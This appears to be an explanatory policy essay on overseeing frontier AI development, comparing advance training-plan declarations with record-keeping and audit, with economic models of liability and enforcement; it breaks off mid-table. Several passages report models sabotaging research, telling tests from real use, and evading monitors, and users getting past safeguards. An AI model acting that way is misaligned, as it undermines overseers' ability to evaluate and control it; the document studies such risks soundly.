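# Overseeing frontier AI development: plans declared in advance or records audited afterwards

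## Background: what can be declared before training and what can be recorded during it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a small number of companies build them. A government can oversee their development in two broad ways. It can ask a company to declare, before it starts, what it will do and why the plan is safe. Or it can let the company proceed, require it to keep records, and have someone independent audit them later. What either approach can achieve depends on which facts about a model exist before training and which emerge only during it.

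A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A training run is the computation that produces or changes those weights. Engineers measure a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and write the total as a power of ten. Governments have used this measure too, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10^26 operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. Governments would rather measure what a model can do, but developers often learn that only after training, so compute serves as a stand-in.

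### How a frontier model is made

Developers spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs of released models. They test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The estimates cover only three companies, have wide error margins and measure dollars rather than operations. Even so, a declaration that covers only the final run leaves out most of the spending. A developer does know its budget and hardware well ahead. OpenAI, for example, committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. But a developer can't know which ideas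 will work until it has run the experiments.

In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, images and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A project of that size requires planning, so much of it is written down beforehand. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists what a company could share before it begins: start and end dates, expected compute, a description of the data, the location of the computers, security measures, the expected level of capability, and which teams will test the model and how long they will have. Belfield argues that companies already have all of this information.

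The dates and chips on that list are plans within the company's control, but the capability level is a forecast based on scaling laws, which are observed regularities that link a model's performance to its size, data and compute. Belfield concedes that training still brings surprises. Compute alone is also a rough guide to capability. Epoch AI has pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model.

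Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. They can decide the methods and a rough budget early, but the number of rounds is harder to fix because they typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They also change their plans along the way. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI could hardly have declared that pause before training, but a log would record it.

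Testing goes on throughout development and intensifies before release. Evaluators run benchmarks (standard sets of problems), and red teams act as attackers. A plan can name the tests, the testers and the time they get. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent about three of them on active work, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Test results become known only after the plan is written, as do failures that nobody designed a test for.

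Companies often use a model internally before releasing it to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this use differs from a public product. Employees may work with versions that comply with any request, and the model may read private code, write new code and launch training runs. The company can decide in advance who gets access and for what purpose, and it can record what the model then does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording, among other things, how long models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Internal systems can also change continuously, without the stable versions that customers expect, so there may be no obvious date on which to assess them. Internal use can last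 for months. According to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), Anthropic began to use its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later.

The developer releases the model either by giving customers access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It chooses the release date, the terms and the safeguards, but finds out only afterwards how people use the model and how they get round the safeguards.

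In practice, training and use overlap. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic has said its staff widely used a Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development.

### An imaginary run

Take an imaginary developer, Fenwick, that plans to train a model by the name of Teasel. Fenwick intends to spend 3 × 10^26 operations on pretraining and a tenth of that, 3 × 10^25, on post-training. It has 100,000 chips in one data centre. Denain and Wu give a formula that turns operations into money:

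cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose each chip peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the figure Denain and Wu use, and costs $2 an hour. At 30% utilisation, pretraining takes about 281 million chip-hours, which comes to 117 days and $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. At 10% utilisation, post-training takes 84 million chip-hours, or 35 days and $170 million. Post-training therefore costs about three-tenths as much as pretraining, although it requires only a tenth of the arithmetic.

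| Stage | What Fenwick knows in February | What Fenwick learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | The results of its trial runs | Whether those results hold at full scale |
| Pretraining | Start on 1 March, end in late June; compute, site and data sources | In week six, engineers find test answers in the data and replace part of it |
| Post-training | Methods; five weeks of work | The first round disappoints; a second one doubles the compute and adds five weeks |
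| Evaluation | The list of tests; four weeks of access for an outside tester | Teasel beats the forecast on cyberattack tests |
| Internal use | Coding help for 200 engineers once the tests are over | A team has had an early version writing training code since July |
| Release | September, with the weights on Fenwick's own servers | The date slips to October; within weeks a user finds a way past the safeguards |

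The second round of post-training raises Teasel's total compute by 9%, from 3.3 × 10^26 to 3.6 × 10^26 operations, but raises the cost by 23%. An overseer who tracked operations and one who tracked spending would therefore disagree about how far Fenwick had departed from its plan.

### From no duty to approval

Under prior declaration, Fenwick files a statement of planned development with an overseer before the work begins. Under records and audit, Fenwick's computers or staff keep logs during the work, and someone independent later examines the logs, the systems and the people. A declaration can include only what is in the middle column of the table, while an audit can also cover events in the right-hand column if Fenwick logged them and kept the logs.

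Both regimes fit on one scale, ordered by how much has to happen before a developer may start:

- **No duty.** Fenwick trains Teasel, and the government hears of it when Fenwick announces the product.
- **Record-keeping.** Fenwick must keep specified logs and open them to an auditor. In February it need tell nobody anything.
- **Notification.** Fenwick must file its plan before 1 March. The overseer receives the plan but has no say over the start.
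- **Mandatory assessment.** Fenwick must also examine the risks and write up the result, perhaps as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The decision to go ahead remains Fenwick's.
- **Approval.** Fenwick may not begin, or may not continue past a set point, until the overseer grants permission.

Belfield's 2024 paper outlines a gradual move up the last three steps as models grow more dangerous, and compares the top step to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes an intermediate option, a compulsory wait. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing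 for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. This would delay internal use without requiring anyone's approval, and the developer could continue training in the meantime.

The scale does not measure severity. A record-keeping duty backed by ruinous fines may constrain Fenwick more than a duty to send notifications that nobody reads. The steps can also be combined, since an overseer who has approved a plan will usually want records to compare with it.

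### When the overseer looks, and whether it can stop the work

When an overseer sees a plan and what it can do about it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Notification, for example, gives the overseer an early look at the plan but no power over it. An overseer that looks later may still be able to act.

Events in June 2026 are a counterexample to the second. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, to the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5, the stronger system beneath it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export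 Controls Directive”* reports that the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities". Anthropic disputed that the flaw justified a shutdown. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. So the government halted the models' use for more than two weeks, after their release and without an approval regime for training.

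It halted their use, but the weights still existed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes in a footnote that a company can end the risks from public access or internal use by stopping either one, but a trained model can still be stolen even if all further training stops. The effect of a power to stop the work therefore depends on the stage at which it is used.

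### Why the timing matters for AI

In mature safety-critical industries, engineers often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances about AI models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and tests before release are poor predictors of real-world behaviour. In one experiment cited in the report, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. These problems hamper both regimes, since Fenwick's forecast in February may be wrong, and an auditor in November may have the right log but not know which entries matter.

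Some harms are permanent. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they have been published or stolen, even if an audit later establishes how the theft happened. But a government that acts early, on thin evidence, may choose a measure that does nothing or does harm. The survey calls this trade-off the "evidence dilemma".

METR lists three risks that can arise before a model is released: outsiders may steal it, insiders may misuse it, and the model, working as an agent, may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research. METR regards testing before release as probably necessary but insufficient. *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues, with some hesitation, that delaying only the release can make matters worse, because the company keeps using the model to build a stronger successor while the public falls further behind. The essay grants that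 such delays probably reduce misuse in the short term. If this argument holds, a law would need to specify whether a check must happen before training, before internal use or before release, because checks at each stage guard against different things.

Finally, developers know far more than their overseers about what data they used, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as trade secrets or security. A public product leaves traces in user reports, outside research and press coverage, but internal use leaves none. Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular, because overseers need information that developers can be compelled to share only through oversight. Neither advance declarations nor later audits solve this by their timing alone, since Fenwick both writes the February declaration and keeps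 the logs.

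## The economics of acting before or after harm

Economists have long compared two ways of making a company careful. A government can set safety rules that the company must meet before it acts, or it can let the company act and make it pay for any harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the comparison its standard form in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. He identified four conditions that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

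Shavell's comparison of safety rules with liability fits frontier AI only roughly. Safety rules resemble mandatory assessment and approval, but liability is narrower than record-keeping and audit. A court awards damages only after someone has suffered harm, whereas an auditor can find a skipped test before it hurts anybody. An audit regime therefore combines a rule set in advance with a later check.

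### Shavell's model

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the first three conditions into mathematics. A company spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best outcome for society is the level of care that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

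A company that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that victims sue after an accident and y is the company's assets. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two expressions are the same and liability alone gives the ideal result. Otherwise the company takes too little care. A regulator, by contrast, knows how harm varies across companies but not how much harm each one could do, so it sets a single standard that suits the average company. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

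In Shavell's numerical example, the possible harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard requires $86.12 of care. Liability did better than this standard when companies had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and also at $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, the standard did better, and liability was too weak to add anything to it. In the first two cases, using both was best. The regulator could then lower the standard to $70 in the first case and $76 in the second, because the threat of a lawsuit led the more dangerous companies to take much more care than the standard required.

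These results assume that each company knows its own risk exactly. Shavell relaxes this assumption in an extension where the company knows one part of the potential harm and the regulator knows another. If the regulator's part is much larger than companies expect, companies take too little care under liability, which strengthens the case for regulation.

### The four conditions applied to frontier AI

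To illustrate a case suited to liability, Shavell describes a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits the neighbour's garage. No authority could know more about that tree than he does. Fenwick, the imaginary developer of Teasel, has a similar advantage because it knows its data, code and failed tests. This favours acting later. But the regulator in the economic model does badly because it has to treat unlike companies alike, whereas there are so few frontier developers that an overseer could study each one separately. A government may also know things that Fenwick doesn't, such as secret intelligence about who is trying to steal model weights. And before training, neither Fenwick nor the government knows much about what Teasel will be able to do. So the first condition points towards liability and audit, but less firmly than in the tree example.

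The company's limited ability to pay, by contrast, favors acting before harm, at least for the worst harms. Suppose Teasel could do $50 billion of harm, Fenwick has $10 billion in assets, and victims would sue successfully half the time. After a disaster Fenwick would pay $5 billion on average, so it would choose its precautions as though the harm were a tenth of its true size. Courts can sometimes make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages, and would double them if half of all injurers escaped, but Fenwick couldn't pay the doubled sum either.

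Shavell mentions nuclear accidents as a risk of this kind, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) treats the liability and insurance rules for nuclear power as a precedent for AI. Compulsory insurance would make more money available. It would also encourage care if the insurer could observe Fenwick's precautions and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer couldn't, Fenwick would have less reason to be careful, because the insurer would bear the loss. This matters little for a fault that costs customers a few million dollars, because a large developer can easily pay that.

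Developers can escape suit for some types of harm. Shavell points to harms that are hard to trace, that appear only after many years, or that are spread so thinly that no single victim has reason to sue. Several AI risks fit this description. The victims of a cyberattack, for example, may never learn which model helped the attackers or whether the attackers had stolen it. This again favours rules set in advance. But good logs make harm easier to trace, so a duty to keep records can strengthen liability even if nobody reviews the records until something goes wrong.

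Shavell sees an underlying advantage for liability in administrative cost, since courts act only if harm occurs, while a regulator has to check companies regardless. The advantage is smaller for an audit regime, because Fenwick must keep its logs, and an auditor must read at least some of them, even in years when nothing happens. The small number of frontier developers also limits the total cost of prior review. Administrative cost still favours acting later, but probably not by enough to outweigh the risk of a loss that no company could pay for.

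### Using both when the required care is uncertain

The same developer can cause small, traceable harms and very large ones, so a government may want both instruments. Shavell's argument for combining them assumes that some companies can't pay for the harm they cause or won't be sued for it. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave a reason to combine them that holds even when a company can pay and its victims always sue. In their model, a company is liable under a negligence rule, so it pays for an accident only if a court later decides that it took too little care. The company has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will require.

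Extra care then benefits the company both by reducing the expected harm and by improving its chances in court. Suppose the expected harm is $100 million and Fenwick is considering another $5 million of safeguards. If courts are fairly predictable, the spending might cut Fenwick's chance of losing a case from 20% to 5%. That is worth $15 million, so Fenwick will spend the money even if the safeguards do almost nothing to prevent harm. If courts are unpredictable, the same spending might cut the chance from 50% to 48%, which is worth only $2 million. Fenwick will also count only about half of any reduction in harm, because it expects to escape liability about half the time.

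Companies can therefore take too much care when the law is mildly uncertain and too little when it is severely uncertain. In this model, a minimum standard set in advance always raises the level of care, so it helps when uncertainty is severe but adds to the excess when uncertainty is mild. When uncertainty is severe, the regulator should set the standard below the ideal level of care, since liability will induce the company to make up the difference. In a 1987 version of the paper, Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that courts might have no settled idea of proper care. Frontier AI is in much the same position now, which supports a modest minimum standard alongside liability.

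The argument assumes that the company knows the minimum standard exactly, that the regulator enforces it without error, and that a court may still demand more. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998), a comment on the article, showed that the argument also requires another, mild assumption. For AI, the first assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because a regulator that can't define adequate care will struggle to write a clear minimum standard.

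### When a fine deters

Unlike damages, a fine for breaking a rule doesn't require that anyone was harmed. For a company that cares only about money, it deters a breach if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose Fenwick can save $50 million by skipping an evaluation that the law requires. A one-off fine of $1 million can't deter it, because Fenwick would still be $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of $1 million a day for 60 days totals $60 million, which deters Fenwick only if the chance of detection is above about 83% (50/60).

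| Penalty for saving $50 million | Average penalty if detection is 25% likely | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once | $0.25 million | None is high enough |
| $1 million a day for 60 days | $15 million | Above 83% |
| $200 million | $50 million | Above 25% |
| $1 billion | $250 million | Above 5% |

The effect of a daily fine also depends on which days count. If the fine runs only from the day of discovery, and Fenwick then completes the evaluation within ten days, it pays $10 million. If the fine runs from the day of the breach, an auditor who arrives a year later can impose $365 million. The gain from skipping the evaluation is also uncertain. Skipping it may put Fenwick a month ahead of a rival, which could be worth far more than the evaluation would have cost. But Fenwick may also lose customers in a scandal, which adds to the penalty without any government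 action.

Fenwick's assets limit the fines it can pay, just as they limit damages. If Fenwick expects to gain $5 billion from a breach and has $10 billion in assets, no fine, however large, will deter it unless detection is more than 50% likely. A company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose. Governments that want to deter such breaches need sanctions other than money, such as prison for executives or a ban on further training.

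### Routine checks, investigations and self-reports

Regulators can raise the probability of detection by spending more on routine monitoring or on investigation, which Mookherjee and Png (1992) compared in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*. A regulator can adjust its investigation effort to the seriousness of an offence, but it must choose how much to monitor before it knows whether anyone has broken a rule. It still has to monitor if some offences aren't reported properly or if investigation is too expensive. Their solution leaves small offences to monitoring, with fines that rise with severity, and deters large ones with the maximum fine and a varying rate of investigation.

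Applied to AI, this would mean routine checks for missing log entries and a full inquiry after something like the theft of a model. The result depends on the regulator learning that a serious offence has occurred and how serious it is. The regulator is least likely to learn this when a model is used internally, because the only people who see a problem may work for the developer.

The developer itself could report the problem. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds this possibility to the standard model of enforcement, in which the regulator catches only some offenders. A company that reports its own breach is sure to be fined, but no more than it would expect to pay on average if it kept quiet. The regulator saves the cost of catching companies that come forward, and those companies avoid the risk of a much larger fine.

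If the fine is $60 million and detection is 50% likely, staying silent costs Fenwick $30 million on average. Reducing the fine to $29 million for companies that report themselves would persuade Fenwick to report. But it would still be $21 million better off than if it had done the evaluation, so the offer doesn't prevent the breach. Deterrence still depends on the chance of catching companies that stay silent. If that chance fell to 5%, the regulator would have to reduce the fine to below $3 million to persuade Fenwick to report. The scheme also can't work if Fenwick's staff never notice that they departed from the plan.

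### Permanent harm and poor foresight

A penalty imposed after harm can prevent that harm only through deterrence. If deterrence fails and the harm is repairable, an audit can still limit it, and damages can compensate the victims. Neither remedy helps much when the harm is permanent, and fining Fenwick would not recover a stolen copy of Teasel. This is a strong reason to review plans in advance, but only if the reviewers can tell a dangerous plan from a safe one.

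Suppose that one training plan in 100 would lead to $50 billion of permanent harm, and that stopping any plan costs $1 billion in lost benefits. Reviewers stop 10% of the safe plans. If they also stop 40% of the dangerous ones, review prevents an average of $200 million of harm per plan submitted, at a cost of about $100 million. If they stop only 10% of the dangerous plans, which is no better than chance, review prevents $50 million of harm at about the same cost. Review breaks even when reviewers stop about a fifth of the dangerous plans.

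If the harm is $500 billion instead, even stopping plans at random is worthwhile, and stopping every plan is better still. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the figure of one in 100, which nobody knows how to measure for AI. People who disagree about that figure can reach opposite conclusions about prior approval even if they agree on every step of the calculation.

### Learning as the work proceeds

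A regulator can spread its decisions over time. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models a regulator that learns more about an activity's harm or benefit only after a company has begun it, when undoing it is costly. It derives when the regulator should commit not to review the activity again, because a company that fears a reversal has less reason to invest. Publishing an AI model's weights, like merging two companies, is hard to undo.

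Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, treated approval, later withdrawal and liability as parts of one problem. In the first phase of their model, a company runs costly experiments and then either introduces the activity or gives up. In the second phase, people continue to learn about the activity while it is in use, and enough bad news leads to its withdrawal. When the activity brings large benefits to others, the law should shield the company from liability, because liability would discourage the company too much. When those benefits are small, liability helps restrain excessive experimentation. If a government uses approval at all, it should make approval lenient.

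That last result is the most relevant to prior declarations, and it depends on the option to withdraw. Lenient approval is a reasonable risk if problems are discovered in time and withdrawal ends the harm. Both conditions hold for many flaws in a product that runs on the developer's servers, but they fail for stolen weights and may fail for a model that has already helped train its successor. The result therefore supports easy approval much more strongly for hosted products than for the release of weights or for powerful models in internal use.

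### Recent disagreements over AI

Legal scholars disagree about whether governments should focus more on preventing harm from AI through rules set in advance or on imposing liability afterwards. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), governments should put more effort into liability, because some AI behavior emerges only in real use and even a sophisticated prior review can't reliably anticipate the damage. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports the opposite view from scholars including Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, who argue that rules in advance can prevent harm, while litigation mostly compensates for it. Scherer adds that an AI system may be hard to control once it exists, but that this doesn't make its development harder to regulate. The difficulty of predicting harm is a serious objection to relying on rules in advance. But compensation also depends on victims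 being able to find the injurer and the injurer being able to pay, and both conditions may fail for the largest AI risks.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), a critique of the European Union's AI Act written during the final negotiations, objected to basing rules on a vast range of possible harms. It noted that societies have usually let technologies develop before regulating them, with exceptions such as nuclear technology and human cloning. It proposed regulating inputs instead, particularly the data that AI systems use in operation. An overseer can check inputs without predicting every harm, though data is only one of the things that make a model dangerous.

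Regulators could also charge developers for risk rather than harm. If Teasel has a one in 1,000 chance of doing $50 billion of damage, the expected harm is $50 million, which Fenwick could pay in advance even though it could never pay for the disaster. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) showed that these taxes fall short of the best outcome for AI, because people disagree about how large the risks are and the regulator can't observe what developers believe. A developer who thinks Teasel is harmless will respond differently to the same tax than one who thinks it is dangerous.

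Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator make two decisions. It first chooses between immediate release and a trial under restricted conditions. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system to the public or must withdraw it. In their economic model, this achieves the best outcome for society by producing information before the public is exposed. Its value for frontier AI therefore depends on how much a trial can reveal about AI systems that may detect that they are being tested.

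## Declaring a training plan and a safety case in advance

An overseer can hold a developer to the decisions in a prior declaration, but a wrong forecast may be nobody's fault.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to share with governments what they could not safely tell the public. Belfield drew up the list of possible disclosures to make that promise more specific. The table below adapts the list to Fenwick and adds the training method and explicit conditions for stopping.

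| Item | What Fenwick could write in February | How far an overseer can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3 × 10^26 operations for pretraining, 3 × 10^25 for post-training | Far for pretraining, less for post-training |
| Hardware and location | 100,000 chips in one named data centre | Far |
| Data | Sources, total size, any biological sequences | Far for the sources, less for what is in them |
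| Method | Model design, then reinforcement learning | Far for the design, less for later stages |
| Forecast capabilities | Expected scores on cyberattack and biology tests, with ranges | Not far |
| Evaluation schedule | Named tests; four weeks for an outside tester | Far for the time, less for whether the tests are good enough |
| Security | Who can reach the weights, and which attackers the defences should stop | Far for the measures, less for whether they work |
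| Conditions for stopping | Pause if Teasel completes three of ten simulated network attacks unaided | Depends on whether Fenwick would accept the cost |

### Which entries are reliable

Compute is the firmest number in the declaration, partly because Fenwick can calculate it in two ways. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compare a method based on hardware with one based on the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. For the design method, engineers often use a rule of thumb:

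operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are pieces of text, roughly words or parts of words, and parameters here are the weights the model uses for each token. If Teasel has 10^12 parameters and Fenwick trains it on 5 × 10^13 tokens, pretraining takes 3 × 10^26 operations. Fenwick's 100,000 chips perform the same number of operations in 117 days at 30% of their peak speed. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two.

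The end date is less certain than the compute. The design and the data determine the number of operations, but the duration also depends on how fast the chips run. The same training takes 140 days at 25% of peak speed and 100 days at 35%. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that a developer give a minimum and a maximum duration. Frequent chip failures need not delay training much. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, chips failed about every three hours, but this reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

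Fenwick also knows where its chips are, but it may not want to publish their location, since rivals could infer its costs and attackers could target the site. Belfield replies that a site drawing a gigawatt of power is hard to hide anyway, and that a company can share the sensitive details with its government alone.

Data is harder to describe accurately. Belfield wants to know, for example, whether a dataset contains biological sequences, which might give a model dangerous skills in biology. Fenwick can answer that from its list of sources. But it could not have declared in February that the data was free of test answers, because its engineers found some in week six. Companies resist describing their data because good data gives them an advantage over rivals. Critics suspect that the companies also want to avoid copyright lawsuits.

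Fenwick settles Teasel's design before pretraining but may change the post-training when it sees the first results. A detailed description of the training method would also be valuable to a competitor. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation partly because it reveals less about how the company trains its models.

The capability forecast is the weakest entry, although it is the one an overseer would most like to trust. According to Erben and colleagues, compute helps predict a model's average performance across many tasks but doesn't reliably predict performance on a single task. Yet dangerous skills, such as breaking into a network, are single tasks. Belfield suggests checking the forecast against the declared compute, data and dates, since scaling laws connect all four. A mismatch would expose a careless or dishonest entry, but the forecast could still be wrong even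 if all four were consistent.

An overseer can at least learn how good a developer's forecasts are. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal to have developers predict test results from early evaluations and face further requirements if they predict badly. If Fenwick gave 90% ranges for ten scores and nine fell inside them, the overseer could place some trust in its next forecast. If only five did, the overseer should treat Fenwick's ranges as much too narrow.

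The evaluation schedule is a promise Fenwick can keep. Belfield values it because anyone can check later whether the named testers got the time and resources the company promised. If training overruns and the release date doesn't move, the testers will have less time.

Security is also largely under Fenwick's control, but a list of security measures doesn't show that they would stop a determined thief. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. A company could tell the public that its security meets its own commitments and tell the government which level it has reached.

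Conditions for stopping often come from a developer's safety framework, its published rules for severe risks across all its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that eight of twelve companies' policies included conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if Meta could not reduce the risk. A declaration can make such a rule specific to one run by naming the test, the score and the person who decides. At $2 per chip-hour, Fenwick's data centre costs $4.8 million a day, so if obeying the rule meant a two-week pause, it would cost $67 million unless Fenwick found other work for the chips.

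### How early a developer can know

Under European law, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross a compute threshold. It therefore matters when a developer can be said to know. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which its knowledge improves:

- **Planning the infrastructure**, 3 to 12 months before training. The developer knows roughly how much compute it could use.
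- **Designing the model**, 1 to 3 months before. It has a rough size and a preliminary plan.
- **Small-scale experiments**, 2 to 6 weeks before. It has tested the design.
- **Committing the resources**, from two weeks to a few days before. It has a final configuration and a confident estimate.
- **Starting the run.** It can measure actual use.
- **Finishing the run**, typically 2 to 6 months later. It knows the total.

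Erben and colleagues recommend notification when the developer commits the resources, because the estimate is good by then and the developer has not yet spent most of the money. Their study is inconsistent about the exact timing. Its summary gives one to three weeks before training in one place and three to four in another, while the detailed timeline gives two weeks at most. In any case, an overseer would have little time to examine the plan. They accept this because they see the first notice mainly as a warning, to be followed by fuller submissions when training ends and when the model is final.

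Erben and colleagues' recommendation works less well when post-training takes the model over the compute threshold. Suppose a smaller developer plans 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 9 × 10^24 of post-training, just under a threshold of 10^26. If its first round of post-training disappoints and it doubles the post-training compute, the total reaches 1.08 × 10^26. The developer could not have known this when it committed its chips. Companies that update a model continuously may have no single point at which they commit chips, and for them Erben and colleagues would tie notification to the decision to adopt a training programme that will cross the threshold within a set period.

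### The American reporting proposal of 2024

The United States came close to a permanent system of advance declarations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent these companies a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024).

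The rule would have applied to any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and to any computing cluster above a certain network speed with a peak of more than 10^20 operations per second. A company would have had to email the bureau on the 15th of January, April, July and October about any such activity planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

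The questions had to cover four subjects:

- training under way or planned, including how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected those
- results from red teams, along with any measures taken in response
- anything else that bore on the model's safety and reliability or on national security

Fenwick would have had to report on 15 October that it planned to start a training run on 1 March, four and a half months later. In the timeline of Erben and colleagues, a developer at that stage is still planning its infrastructure, and its compute estimate is very uncertain. If Fenwick had decided on the run in November, it would have reported it on 15 January. If it had decided on 16 January, the bureau might not have heard until 15 April, six weeks after training began. The separate rule for clusters would not have covered Fenwick's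 data centre, because its chips together peak at 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, 1% below the limit.

A quarterly schedule can therefore miss the start of a run. Unlike a single notice, though, it could have given the bureau Fenwick's plans in January and its test results later in the year through the same channel.

The proposal did not give the bureau power to delay or forbid a training run. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about the industries that supply national defence. The bureau therefore argued that the government had to know whether reliable AI models would be available for defence and whether adversaries could misuse them. It estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It promised to keep the answers confidential.

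One weakness was that the bureau would have depended on what each company chose to write. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended a voluntary channel through which employees and outsiders could report too.

The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the rule, though the 1950 statute remained. This ended the prospect of a regular federal reporting duty before companies had filed under it.

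### How a safety case works

The American proposal would have collected facts about a run. In a safety case, the developer also has to explain why those facts make the run acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already write such cases, and Belfield has proposed that AI developers write them before large training runs.

The developer begins with a claim specific enough to dispute. "Teasel is safe" is too vague, because a model that is safe on an isolated computer may be dangerous with internet access. So the developer also states who can use the model, for what, with which safeguards and for how long. It then gives an argument, which breaks the main claim into smaller ones that together would make it true. Finally, it attaches evidence to each smaller claim, such as test results, security inspections or records from earlier models.

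The simplest argument a developer can make in a safety case is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. If the model has the ability, the developer can argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model reliably behaves well. A developer can also make the case without trusting the model, by relying on safeguards around it such as limits on what it can access and monitoring of what it does. The developer then has to show that these safeguards would work even if the model tried to get round them.

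Fenwick might write one version of Teasel's case before training and another before release:

| | Before training, in February | Before release, in September |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fenwick can train Teasel and store its weights with an acceptably low risk of a major cyberattack | Fenwick can sell access to Teasel for six months with an acceptably low risk of a major cyberattack |
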